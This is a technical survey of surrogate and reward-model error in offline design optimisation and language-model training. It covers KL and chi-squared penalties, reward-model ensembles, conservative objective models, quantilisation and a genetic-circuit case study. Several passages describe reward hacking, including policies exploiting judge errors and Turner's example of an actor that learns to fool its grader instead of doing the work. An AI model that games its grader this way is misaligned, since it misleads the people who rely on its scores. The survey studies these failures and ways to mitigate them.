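For some problems, no offline method can guarantee a good result. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several results of this kind, including one by Balkanski and Singer on convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. They constructed a family of these functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can query the functions finds the minimum easily, and a model can learn to predict them with a small average error from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no algorithm that sees only such samples can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The minimum depends on how the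 variables divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the crucial part of that division. Ma and Zhao's examples showed that picking the top-scoring candidate can fail, and this result shows that no other way of using the samples can guarantee a near-minimal value on these functions either.

Qian and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result: the surrogate only has to be accurate along the path that the search takes. Suppose a search moves downhill on a convex problem, and the surrogate's slope is within ζ of the reference's slope at every design it visits. With a suitable step size, the average of the first T designs then scores within

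(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the minimum, where G is the steepest slope of the reference and D is the greatest distance across the design space. The first term vanishes as the search takes more steps, and the second stays. If ζ is 0.05 and D is 2, the remaining error is at most 0.1. An offline team can't check the condition, because that would take reference slopes at new designs.

### A limit on distance from known behaviour

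Language-model developers usually subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which keeps the two close. How much this protects depends on the reward model's errors, meaning the reward minus the judge's score. Suppose the errors on the starting policy's answers average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' bound, the average error of a policy within K nats of the starting one is then at most σ√(2K). At 2 nats the limit is 2σ, so if the average reward has risen by 3σ, the judge's average score must have risen by at least σ.

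The guarantee fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues showed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ordinary problem. The penalty measures distance from the starting policy, but the answers people compared to train the reward model often came from some other model, so the reward model can be unreliable even on answers close to the starting policy's. The penalty also discourages moving towards answers that the reward model scores reliably just as much as moving towards answers it doesn't.

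Developers also have to choose the size of the limit. Aouad and colleagues' law implies that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The penalty did no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it did not prevent over-optimisation against Liu and colleagues' small judges.

### Measuring distance by states visited

For systems that act over many steps, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues argue that developers should compare the states that two policies visit instead of their action probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 choices on each trip, and at one of them its old policy took a short cut along a railway line 1 per cent of the time. A new policy always takes the short cut and is otherwise identical. The KL divergence for the trip is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.005 per choice, but after the change the robot goes on to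 places the old policy rarely visited. Another policy might use a different but equivalent motor command at every step, which produces a large KL divergence but exactly the same route. A KL penalty loose enough to permit this harmless change will also permit the dangerous short cut.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative change in these frequencies, weighted by how often the old policy visits each state. To see what this can guarantee, let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions of the old policy, and scale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²), and changing the frequencies can lower the average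 remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). So

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)

If r is 0.9, the χ² divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.28. The bound holds however heavy the tails are, as long as the variance is finite. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.013 has a χ² divergence of about 1,000, so a χ² penalty would have strongly discouraged it.

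When a language model writes a single answer, the state is just the text so far, so the KL divergence over whole answers already accounts for which states the model visits. Any advantage in this setting has to come from using χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual one in several simulated tasks, including language-model training. But developers usually need another learned model to estimate how often a policy visits each state, and they can't measure r without some access to the true reward.

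### Disagreement within an ensemble

A team can also train several surrogates on the same data and distrust a candidate when their predictions differ. A common pessimistic score is

average prediction − c × standard deviation of the predictions

where a larger c means more caution. Another is the lowest prediction in the ensemble. Both assume that the members' errors differ where the members are wrong.

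Eisenstein and colleagues tested this assumption on reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between copies, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But two models fine-tuned from different copies ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for dialogue. Models fine-tuned from the same copy ranked the same answer first more often, and tended to overrate the same answers.

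The Bradley–Terry model fixes only differences in reward, so one reward model in an ensemble might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Their ensembles of five did better than single reward models, especially when the members differed in pretraining. Taking the lowest score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

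Ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because the models in each ensemble shared some errors and training amplified those errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal shared errors. Suppose J judges have errors of variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the judges share the same baseline, then

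- variance of the error in their average score = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- average disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five judges have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error in their average score has variance 0.20σ², and the expected variance among their scores is 0.80σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, these values become 0.84σ² and 0.16σ². The correlated judges are therefore much less accurate as a group, but a pessimistic score would penalise their answers less because they agree more.

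Shared errors also reduce the protection that averaging judges' scores gives against search. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the best of K answers has an expected regret of at most 2√(2v ln K). Here v depends on the spread of the error in the average score and, for normal errors, is the first of the two variances. Compared with one judge, five independent judges lower this limit by 55 per cent, but five judges with a correlation of 0.8 lower it by only 8 per cent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a similar result for large ensembles, in which adding members that share a bias leads to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

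Analysing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if long answers were one point better. Detecting the error requires a score from outside the ensemble. One stronger judge isn't enough, because random noise in its scores can't be distinguished from an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside scores can be enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, as might be true of an exact checker and a separate judge.

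Pessimism can fail for simpler reasons too, and Flynn reports that risk-averse rewards failed in the design of genetic circuits.

### Training the surrogate to score unfamiliar designs low

Trabucco and colleagues change how the surrogate learns. Their method, conservative objective models (COMs), trains a network to minimise

½ × mean squared error on the data + α × (average prediction on designs found by search − average prediction on the data)

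The first term is ordinary fitting. The program calculates the second by taking 50 uphill steps on the current network from designs in the dataset. The designs it reaches are the ones a real search would find, so training lowers their predicted scores and raises those of the recorded designs. After training, the final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, which keeps it in the region where training lowered the scores.

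If α is too small, the network still predicts scores that are too high for new designs, and if it is too large, the search stays close to designs already in the data. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues instead set a maximum gap between the two average predictions and have the program adjust α to keep the gap within that limit.

They prove that with a large enough α, the predictions for the designs the search reaches are no higher on average than the true scores. The proof assumes that the true score changes at a limited rate between neighbouring designs, and it relies on a simplified theory of how neural networks learn. The guarantee covers disappointment but not regret, because a surrogate whose predictions are never too high can still predict such a low score for the best design that the search misses it.

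A related result by Ma and Zhao requires no assumption about the network. If a surrogate overrates at most a fraction p of candidates by more than τ, and a search chooses from N random candidates, then the winner's true score is at least its predicted score minus τ with a probability of at least 1 − Np. For 4,096 candidates and a p of one in 100,000, this bound is 96 per cent. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is that small, a team would need about 300,000 random checks without an overestimate of more than τ. The result also doesn't cover candidates from a gradient search, which come from a different distribution.

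### Tests on offline design tasks

*Design-Bench* (2022) is a standard set of offline tasks from biology, materials science and robotics. On seven of them, Trabucco and colleagues report an average normalised score of 0.985 for COMs. Plain gradient ascent on one network scored 0.750, while gradient ascent on an ensemble scored 0.852 using the average prediction and 0.829 using the lowest. The advantage looks smaller in Qian and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 25 methods on five tasks, where COMs had a mean rank of 10.3, against 11.6 for using an ensemble's lowest prediction and 12.0 for plain gradient ascent.

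The scores for each task show that the benefit varies:

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | Lowest of an ensemble | COMs | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA sequence, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
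| DNA sequence, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

On the ant robot, gradient ascent produced designs much worse than the best one already in the data, and the ensemble barely helped. Conservative training prevented this failure, but did slightly worse than gradient ascent on the three tasks where ascent already worked, the superconductor and the two DNA sequences. A team that doesn't know in advance whether gradient ascent will work on its task might reasonably accept slightly worse results.

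UGTL, Qian and colleagues' own method, had the best mean rank, 3.1. It links recorded designs into paths of short steps that mostly improve the score, and follows the surrogate's slope more closely where the models in an ensemble agree. It then trains a generative network to continue these paths. UGTL sorts the leading candidates into 128 clusters and returns the best design from each, which improved the average result on all five tasks compared with returning the 128 designs with the highest predicted scores. If the surrogate overrates one cluster, only one design in the batch comes from it.

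The second-place method (mean rank 4.8) trains the surrogate to put designs in the right order. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a recent call for the field to move from predicting scores to ranking. Ma and Zhao support this move by proving that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool exactly when the surrogate never reverses two candidates whose true scores differ by more than ε.

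These benchmarks are easier than many offline problems in that each method submits 128 designs and is scored only on the best one, so 127 bad designs do no harm. A team that can build only one prototype, or a controller that acts at once, can't discard bad designs this way. In three of Trabucco and colleagues' tasks, including the superconductors, the "true" score itself came from a random forest or a neural network fitted to data. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, notes that people tend to understand the underlying mechanism less well as tasks move from mathematical functions towards scientific design. A high benchmark score therefore shows that a method copes with surrogate error, but gives little information about reference error.

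### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilisation restrains the choice itself. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the rule: start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, rank them by predicted score, and choose at random from the top fraction q. If D(a) is an action's probability under the trusted distribution, its new probability is D(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm

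expected harm ≤ expected harm under the trusted distribution / q

Suppose engineers have 1,000 car bodies that they consider reasonable, and a surrogate gives them scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One body has a hidden fault that would cost 500 points, and nobody knows which. A body picked at random has an expected harm of 0.5. In the worst case, the surrogate gives the faulty body the highest score:

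| Rule | Average surrogate score | Expected harm, worst case | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 at random | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| Highest score | 100 | 500 | −400 |

In this example, 10 per cent is the best fraction. A smaller one adds little to the score and multiplies the possible harm.

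Quantilisation limits the harm from a fault whether only the surrogate misses it or the simulation does too, provided the trusted distribution rarely causes that harm in the real world. An ensemble or a conservative surrogate addresses only the surrogate's errors relative to the simulation, so neither helps if the simulation also omits the fault. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. A KL penalty sets no such limit on individual answers.

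Penalising unusual actions and then taking the highest-scoring one doesn't provide this protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent still settles on a single action, which may carry all the hidden harm. Among policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, quantilisation achieves the highest average predicted score.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the bound depends on hidden effects being mostly harmful. If they can also be very good, large benefits and large harms could cancel out in the trusted distribution, but the top fraction might contain only the harms. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted distribution has a guarantee. When hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from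 either copying or full maximisation, rather than anything in between.

Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilisers learned from the top fraction of human demonstrations and had higher true scores than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser using the top 1 per cent did much better in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilisers only approximated the ideal rule, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

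Long sequences of decisions weaken the bound. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row and the agent draws each from the top 10 per cent, the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and that the method depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. A very accurate model of one person is a poor choice if it predicts nearly the same action every time, because the top 10 per cent would barely differ from the rest.

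### Whether to maximise a grader at all

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to a design that makes these restraints necessary, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. Some possible plans receive high grades because they fool the grader, so a capable actor will look for them. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about what the mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child understands her better, it finds ways to get a high rating without doing the work.

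Turner argues that the complexity of human values isn't what leads an actor to exploit its grader, because a sufficiently capable actor would also exploit a grader for a simple task, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry. Turner instead proposes using the grader only during training, to produce a system that cares about the work itself and has no reason to search for the grader's mistakes.

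One reply is that the first child also has to judge plans, and can be wrong about which ones involve hard work. Turner accepts that some optimiser's curse is unavoidable but thinks its severity varies greatly. Someone comparing three research projects may overrate one with little harm, but a search over every possible sequence of actions is far more likely to find a disastrous error. On this view, the objection applies much less to engineering design, because a car shape cannot manipulate the engineers, although a search over 16 shape parameters may still find one that the drag network overrates.

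Another reply is to use a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-graded fraction of a distribution of plans instead of looking for the plan with the highest grade. Turner doubts that anyone can specify a suitable distribution and fraction. If the distribution gives all possible plans equal probability, there may be no fraction in which most plans achieve the goal. A distribution based on human behaviour avoids this problem, but limits how far the system can improve on what people already do.

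Under Turner's alternative, training can still find a grader's errors even if the system isn't trying to exploit them, as it did with the invented rules of Liu and colleagues' language model. Developers would also need to know whether training had produced the first kind of child or the second, and they can't learn this from the grades while the two behave alike.

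## Failure and remedies measured together in genetic-circuit design

Trust regions, multi-fidelity searches and offline restraints come from different fields, and researchers have mostly tested them on different problems, so their results are hard to compare. Flynn tried several remedies on one problem, the design of genetic circuits. It was small enough to score every design at every level of simulation, and so to measure exactly how much each choice lost.

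### Logic gates made of genes

A cell starts to read a gene when the enzyme RNA polymerase attaches to a promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of the gene. Some genes produce repressors, proteins that block particular promoters. *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display* (Shin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build a NOR gate from these parts. Two input promoters drive one repressor gene. If either promoter is active, the cell makes the repressor, which switches off the gate's output promoter. That output can serve as the input to another gate. With only one input, the gate is a NOT gate. Two NOT gates feeding a NOR gate make an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are present.

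Circuits like these let a cell respond to its surroundings. NIST, the US standards agency, describes circuits that respond to oxygen or glucose levels. *Precision design of stable genetic circuits* (Park, Espah Borujeni and colleagues, 2020) mentions bacteria that act as living medicines.

Once designers have settled the wiring, they still have to choose a repressor for each gate from a library of measured ones. The simplest of Flynn's five levels checks only the wiring. The next one, which is the surrogate in this study, predicts the average output of each gate from its input x:

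output = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + (x/K)ⁿ)

The four constants come from laboratory measurements of that gate. For one of Shin and colleagues' gates, y_min is 0.004, y_max is 7.1, K is 0.12 and n is 3.3. An input of 0.01 gives an output of about 7.1, and an input of 2 gives about 0.005. The surrogate uses each gate's output as the next gate's input, then divides the circuit's weakest "on" output by its strongest "off" output. The score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so this gate alone would score about 3.2.

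The other three levels serve as references:

- **Cell-to-cell variation.** Identical cells don't all glow equally brightly. The signal-quality score is the gap between the average "on" and "off" outputs, minus the standard deviations of both, all on a logarithmic scale. A circuit with a gap of 3.0 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 2.0, which is worse than one with a gap of 2.8 and standard deviations of 0.2. A second score, signal separation, divides the gap by the typical spread and ignores which output is brighter.
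- **Growth burden.** Each gate slows the cell's growth by a measured amount. The simulator multiplies the gates' relative growth rates and reports the worst result for any combination of inputs. Gates that allow 95, 90 and 80 per cent of normal growth would together allow 68 per cent.
- **Response speed.** The simulator calculates how long the output takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its change after the inputs switch.

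Since the surrogate is a fixed formula, it has no training data that the search could move outside, and its disagreement with each reference is determined before the search begins. The study therefore isolates the mismatch between levels from the scatter that a network would add by learning from too few examples. It includes two kinds of mismatch, because the signal-quality score is a more detailed measure of roughly the same property as the surrogate, whereas growth burden is a different property that the surrogate leaves out.

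### Fidelity regret

Flynn defines fidelity regret as

(highest reference score of any design) − (reference score of the design with the highest surrogate score)

Dividing the regret by the range of reference scores gives the normalised regret, which is 0 for the best design and 1 for the worst. If growth scores run from 0.2 to 1.0 and the design the surrogate ranks highest scores 0.6, the normalised regret is 0.5. Lee and colleagues calculated a similar loss for plain filtering in chemistry but did not normalise it.

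The five libraries contain between 6 and 20 gates. Three are for the bacterium *E. coli*, one for yeast and one for a gut bacterium. Choosing three or four different gates from a library, with two wirings for each number of gates, gives 21,362 designs. Flynn grouped the results into 72 cells, each combining one library, one wiring and one reference. Normalised regret averaged 0.369. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 cells and exactly zero in only six.

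| Reference | Median normalised regret | Median percentile of the surrogate's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.195 | 93rd |
| Signal separation | 0.241 | 94th |
| Growth burden | 0.467 | 55th |

A randomly picked design would average the 50th percentile, so the surrogate was barely better than chance for growth. Across the libraries, the rank correlation between gates' surrogate and growth scores ranged from −0.26 to 0.26, compared with 0.50 to 0.89 for the cell-to-cell scores.

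The yeast library had a mean regret of 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth burden. A team that validated the surrogate on signals alone would have considered it fairly safe, then chosen circuits that badly slow cell growth. Shin and colleagues encountered this conflict between signal quality and growth in the laboratory. While they were improving their gates, a chance mutation increased the copies of circuit DNA in each cell about fivefold. This improved the gates, so the team kept the mutation and designed circuits around it. The circuits gave the right outputs, but they slowed growth in some states and picked up mutations that broke them in longer experiments. The team eventually redesigned the gates and started again.

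The surrogate can also give nearly equal scores to designs that score very differently on the reference. In 49 of 120 cells in a wider set that also included combined references, Flynn found another design within 0.001 of the surrogate's highest score, or about 0.2 per cent in the ratio of "on" to "off". Choosing a different design from those nearly tied typically changed the normalised regret by 0.126, and in one case by 0.697.

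The finding that regret is common is more reliable than any individual value. In one cell for the gut bacterium, a normalised regret of 0.870 for response speed means only that the chosen circuit takes about 22 per cent longer to respond than the fastest one, because all the designs have similar speeds. Flynn also placed each set of gates in one fixed order, although swapping their positions can change the scores. Allowing every order would give 432,372 designs. In the worst of the 72 cells, a chain of three yeast gates, the design that the surrogate ranked highest was almost the worst of 220 for growth, with a regret of 0.999. When Flynn allowed every order, that regret fell to 0.123. Across the eight cells checked exhaustively, regret rose in three and fell in five, but stayed above zero in all of them.

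### Why checking the wiring isn't enough

*GenCircuit-RL*, an earlier paper by Flynn on training language models to write circuit designs, describes a reward with five stages of checks, from whether the code runs to whether the circuit behaves correctly. Even an exact check of the logic does not avoid the problem, because for a given wiring it gives every valid choice of gates the same score. Picking at random among these ties would give an expected regret of 0.541.

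Flynn then asked how much a stricter checker could achieve by banning some gates and letting the surrogate choose among the remaining designs. Flynn used the reference scores to choose the best possible list of permitted gates that left at least a quarter of the designs available. Mean regret fell from 0.344 to 0.058 over 52 cells, but it was still above zero in 30 of them, including 17 of the 20 cells for growth burden. No real checker could do as well, because it would have to work without the reference scores.

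### Searching harder on the surrogate

High regret at the surrogate's optimum would matter less if practical searches stopped well short of it. Flynn ran reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search on the surrogate in 16 set-ups, then scored the returned designs on growth burden. On a scale where 0 is the best growth score and 1 is the growth score of the design the surrogate ranks highest, they scored between 0.79 and 3.25. Values above 1 mean that a search can miss the surrogate's optimum and return a design with a worse growth score.

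Flynn used a matched control to separate the effect of a poor match between surrogate and reference from the effect of searching. It selected designs by surrogate score from one set of proposals for a three-gate yeast AND circuit, then scored the same selections on two references. The surrogate's top-ranked design has a regret of 0.771 for growth burden but happens to be the best design for signal separation.

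| Search pressure | Regret on growth burden | Regret on signal separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.558 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.674 | 0.199 |
| Surrogate's favourite | 0.771 | 0.000 |

As the search gets closer to the design the surrogate scores highest, each regret approaches its value for that design. More search is harmful on one reference and helpful on the other, so a team can't decide how hard to search without knowing which case it is in.

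Language models with fixed weights proposed the designs. When Anthropic's models saw the surrogate scores of their earlier designs and revised them, mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. In an evolutionary version, where the models also saw the scores, mean regret rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations. Flynn also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the models did not see the scores. As n grew, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5, going from 0.880 to 0.885.

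This is weak evidence for hiding the score from a model. Regret under best-of-n was higher than the final regret with feedback. For Opus, best-of-n regret had already reached that of the surrogate's top-ranked design, so it had little room to rise. Each average also comes from only nine or ten runs.

Over 44 matched cells, Opus, the more capable model, found the exact surrogate optimum in 86.4 per cent of runs and Haiku in 60.0 per cent. But Opus's regret was slightly higher, by 0.053 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105). A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can't be compared because most of its answers reached the length limit before it had finished the design.

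### Remedies at equal budget

Flynn next gave eight scoring methods the equivalent of two seconds of computing each, enough for about 2,130 evaluations of the surrogate, 970 of growth burden or 32 of cell-to-cell variation. The runs covered the yeast library and one *E. coli* library. In the results below, 0 means the search did as well as the surrogate's top-ranked design, a negative number means it did worse, and 1 means it found the best design on the reference.

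| Score used in the search | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Reference alone | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Surrogate plus learned correction | 0.770 | over budget | −0.479 | over budget |
| Average of 8 altered surrogates | 0.065 | −1.011 | −1.925 | 0.149 |
| Worst case of 8 altered surrogates | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |

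Searching on the reference alone worked best where the reference took little computing. Evaluating growth burden takes only about twice as long as evaluating the surrogate, so there is little reason to use the surrogate for it. For signal quality, the computing budget ran out after about 32 evaluations of the reference. On the yeast library, neither search method improved on its starting designs, and the result was worse than searching on the surrogate. On the *E. coli* library, searching on the reference with the same number of evaluations did better than searching on the surrogate, so the benefit depends on the library as well as on computing time.

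For the learned correction, Flynn ran the reference on 64 designs, fitted a model to the difference between the two scores, and added its predictions to the surrogate. This recovered most of the loss on yeast growth. On *E. coli* growth it improved on the surrogate alone but still ended below the design the surrogate ranked highest. For signal quality, the 64 reference runs alone would have taken about four seconds, twice the total time budget. Choosing the 64 designs adaptively did no better than choosing them passively.

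A separate test shows that corrections can fail because they extrapolate poorly to designs with high surrogate scores. When Flynn trained correction models for signal quality on a random sample of designs, R², the share of variation explained, was between 0.52 and 0.97 on the other designs. When Flynn trained them on designs below the 90th percentile of surrogate score and tested them on those above it, R² ranged from 0.70 down to −1.33. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average. On the yeast library, applying the correction to these high-scoring designs gave errors 34 per cent larger than applying none. The growth correction was more accurate, with a median R² of 0.74 on the designs that searches returned, compared with 0.21 for signal quality. Flynn attributes this to two simple features of the gates that predict most of the growth difference.

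The worst-case method scores each design with eight versions of the surrogate, made by slightly changing its parameters, and takes roughly the lowest score. It did worse than the plain surrogate in three of the four columns. All eight versions share a formula that omits growth burden and cell-to-cell variation, so they can agree on a design that scores badly on both references. The rank correlation between their disagreement and the true shortfall had a median size of only 0.094. In a larger comparison of 608 cautious choices, caution improved the result in 61, worsened it in 137 and left 410 unchanged. Reward-model ensembles have the same problem of shared errors. These results aren't evidence against conservative objective models, which lower the scores of designs that a search finds instead of relying on disagreement.

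Flynn also split the budget between the surrogate and the reference, on the yeast library only. For growth burden, switching from the surrogate to the reference after a quarter of the budget recovered 0.890 of the loss, and switching halfway recovered 0.783. Reversing the order recovered only 0.169, presumably because searching with the surrogate then moved away from the good designs found with the reference. None of these schedules beat the reference alone, which recovered 0.944. For signal quality, none differed clearly from the surrogate alone.

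### Re-scoring the surrogate's favourites

The most dependable remedy was to run the reference on the designs with the highest surrogate scores, using 34 per cent of the budget, and then pick the one with the best reference score. Flynn tested this over 360 combinations of library, wiring, reference and budget, measuring excess regret, which is the regret above the lowest achievable in each combination. Mean excess regret was 0.016, compared with 0.305 for the surrogate alone and 0.034 for the reference alone.

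| Reference | Excess regret, surrogate alone | Excess regret, re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Signal separation | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Growth burden | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response speed | 0.363 | 0.038 |

Re-scoring beat the surrogate alone in 330 combinations. Against the reference alone, it won in 161, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses rather than from winning more often. These figures are on a different scale from the comparison of scoring methods above, so one set can't be subtracted from the other.

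Re-scoring requires less of the surrogate than the other methods do, because the surrogate only has to put one good design on the shortlist, not rank it first. Even a surrogate whose scores were unrelated to growth would do limited harm. A shortlist of 34 designs would then be a random sample, and the best of 34 random designs beats about 97 per cent of all designs on average. The main risks are a surrogate that ranks the best designs low and a problem where very few designs are good. Lee and colleagues' xenon–krypton task had very few good designs, and plain filtering failed there despite a nearly perfect rank correlation.

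More elaborate rules added little. Four adaptive multi-fidelity methods came within 0.106 of the best simple rule once the budget allowed at least 128 reference runs. Flynn had rebuilt these methods from published descriptions, which may have weakened them. Another rule, which estimated the correlation between surrogate and reference before deciding whether to re-score, had a mean excess regret of 0.017. However, measuring the correlation on signal quality and applying it to growth burden added as much as 0.355 to the regret.

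In larger design spaces, a team can't score every design to find its fidelity regret, but it can estimate the regret from a sample. In Flynn's tests, a random sample of 800 designs underestimated normalised regret by 0.008 on average, compared with 0.103 for a sample of ten. Sampling only the designs the surrogate ranked highest underestimated it at every sample size tested, because this leaves out good designs that the surrogate ranks low.

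### What the simulated results leave open

The study has one author and covers five libraries, which is too few to show which properties of a library cause high regret. Flynn chose and tested the 34 per cent share on the same data, with no library held back, so a new library might favour a different share. Flynn did not release the code or the scores of individual designs with the paper. Only one library has measured response times, and the other four use default values. One published *E. coli* table also contains a misplaced decimal point. In a separate check, correcting it lowered the regret for signal quality from 1.176 to 0.879 on the unnormalised scale.

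A larger uncertainty is that Flynn tested no complete circuit in a living cell. Other laboratories have tested complete circuits in living cells, using designs based on similar measurements of single gates. *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016), which introduced Cello, the software behind these gate libraries, reports that 45 of 60 circuits worked in every state and that 92 per cent of all output states matched the predictions. Shin and colleagues built 20 small circuits and found that a model that added the two input promoters together explained 45 per cent of the variation in their outputs. A repressor bound to one promoter can block the enzyme coming from the promoter before it, and including this effect in the model raised the figure to 76 per cent. They then used the improved model to design seven larger circuits, which worked in all 112 states.

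The physical layout matters too. Park and colleagues moved circuits from separate rings of DNA into the bacterial genome, where an AND gate with two promoters in front of one gene fell far short of its predicted "on" output. Giving each promoter its own copy of the gene brought the results close to the predictions. Five circuits built this way behaved as designed, except for two "off" outputs that were too high.

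These comparisons concern output signals, so they don't directly test the growth scores, where Flynn found the largest regrets. Multiplying the gates' separate growth rates assumes that their effects are independent, which may not be true when gates compete for the same enzymes.

Newer methods can measure complete circuits in far greater numbers. Rice University's *Scientists demonstrate first-time use of AI for genetic circuit design* describes CLASSIC, a technique that builds hundreds of thousands of circuits or more at once, puts them into human cells and sorts the cells by how brightly they glow. A model trained on the results then predicts the brightness of circuits that nobody has measured. This would give designers a reference based on whole circuits, but a reference that records only brightness would still leave out the burden a circuit places on cell growth.

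## The gap between the expensive computation and the real goal

Trust regions, multi-fidelity searches and re-scored shortlists all judge designs by the expensive computation R, so at best they find the design with the highest R. If that design is not the best one for the real goal, these methods are more likely than a cruder search to pick it anyway.

Evidence about the reference error, R − G, has to come from outside R. The most direct source is experiments, in which the team builds some designs and measures them. Experiments are slow, so samples are small, and they often measure only a closer stand-in for the goal than R. For example, a protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still fail as a medicine. Records of designs in use cover conditions that no laboratory reproduces, but they arrive late and exclude the designs that nobody chose. An easier option is a second measure that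 the search did not optimise, such as a simulator with different assumptions or, for a language model, an exam with known answers. It exposes only the errors it doesn't share with R, and it becomes less informative once a team starts using it to select designs.

### Protein binders

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, and designers now use computers to generate small proteins that do this. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold calculates the shape a candidate and its target would form together, and a confidence score for that shape. Early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 candidates in the laboratory to find ones that bound. Designers now rank candidates by the confidence score first and often test only tens or hundreds. Here the confidence score is R, and laboratory binding is the closest quick measurement of G.

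The largest recent test is in Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, ran design campaigns without human input into design decisions and delivered 30 ranked designs for each target. They screened candidates by running three structure predictors once each and ranked the finalists by running each predictor five times, so the screening score was a lower-compute version of the ranking score. Two contract laboratories then made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 (27 per cent) bound.

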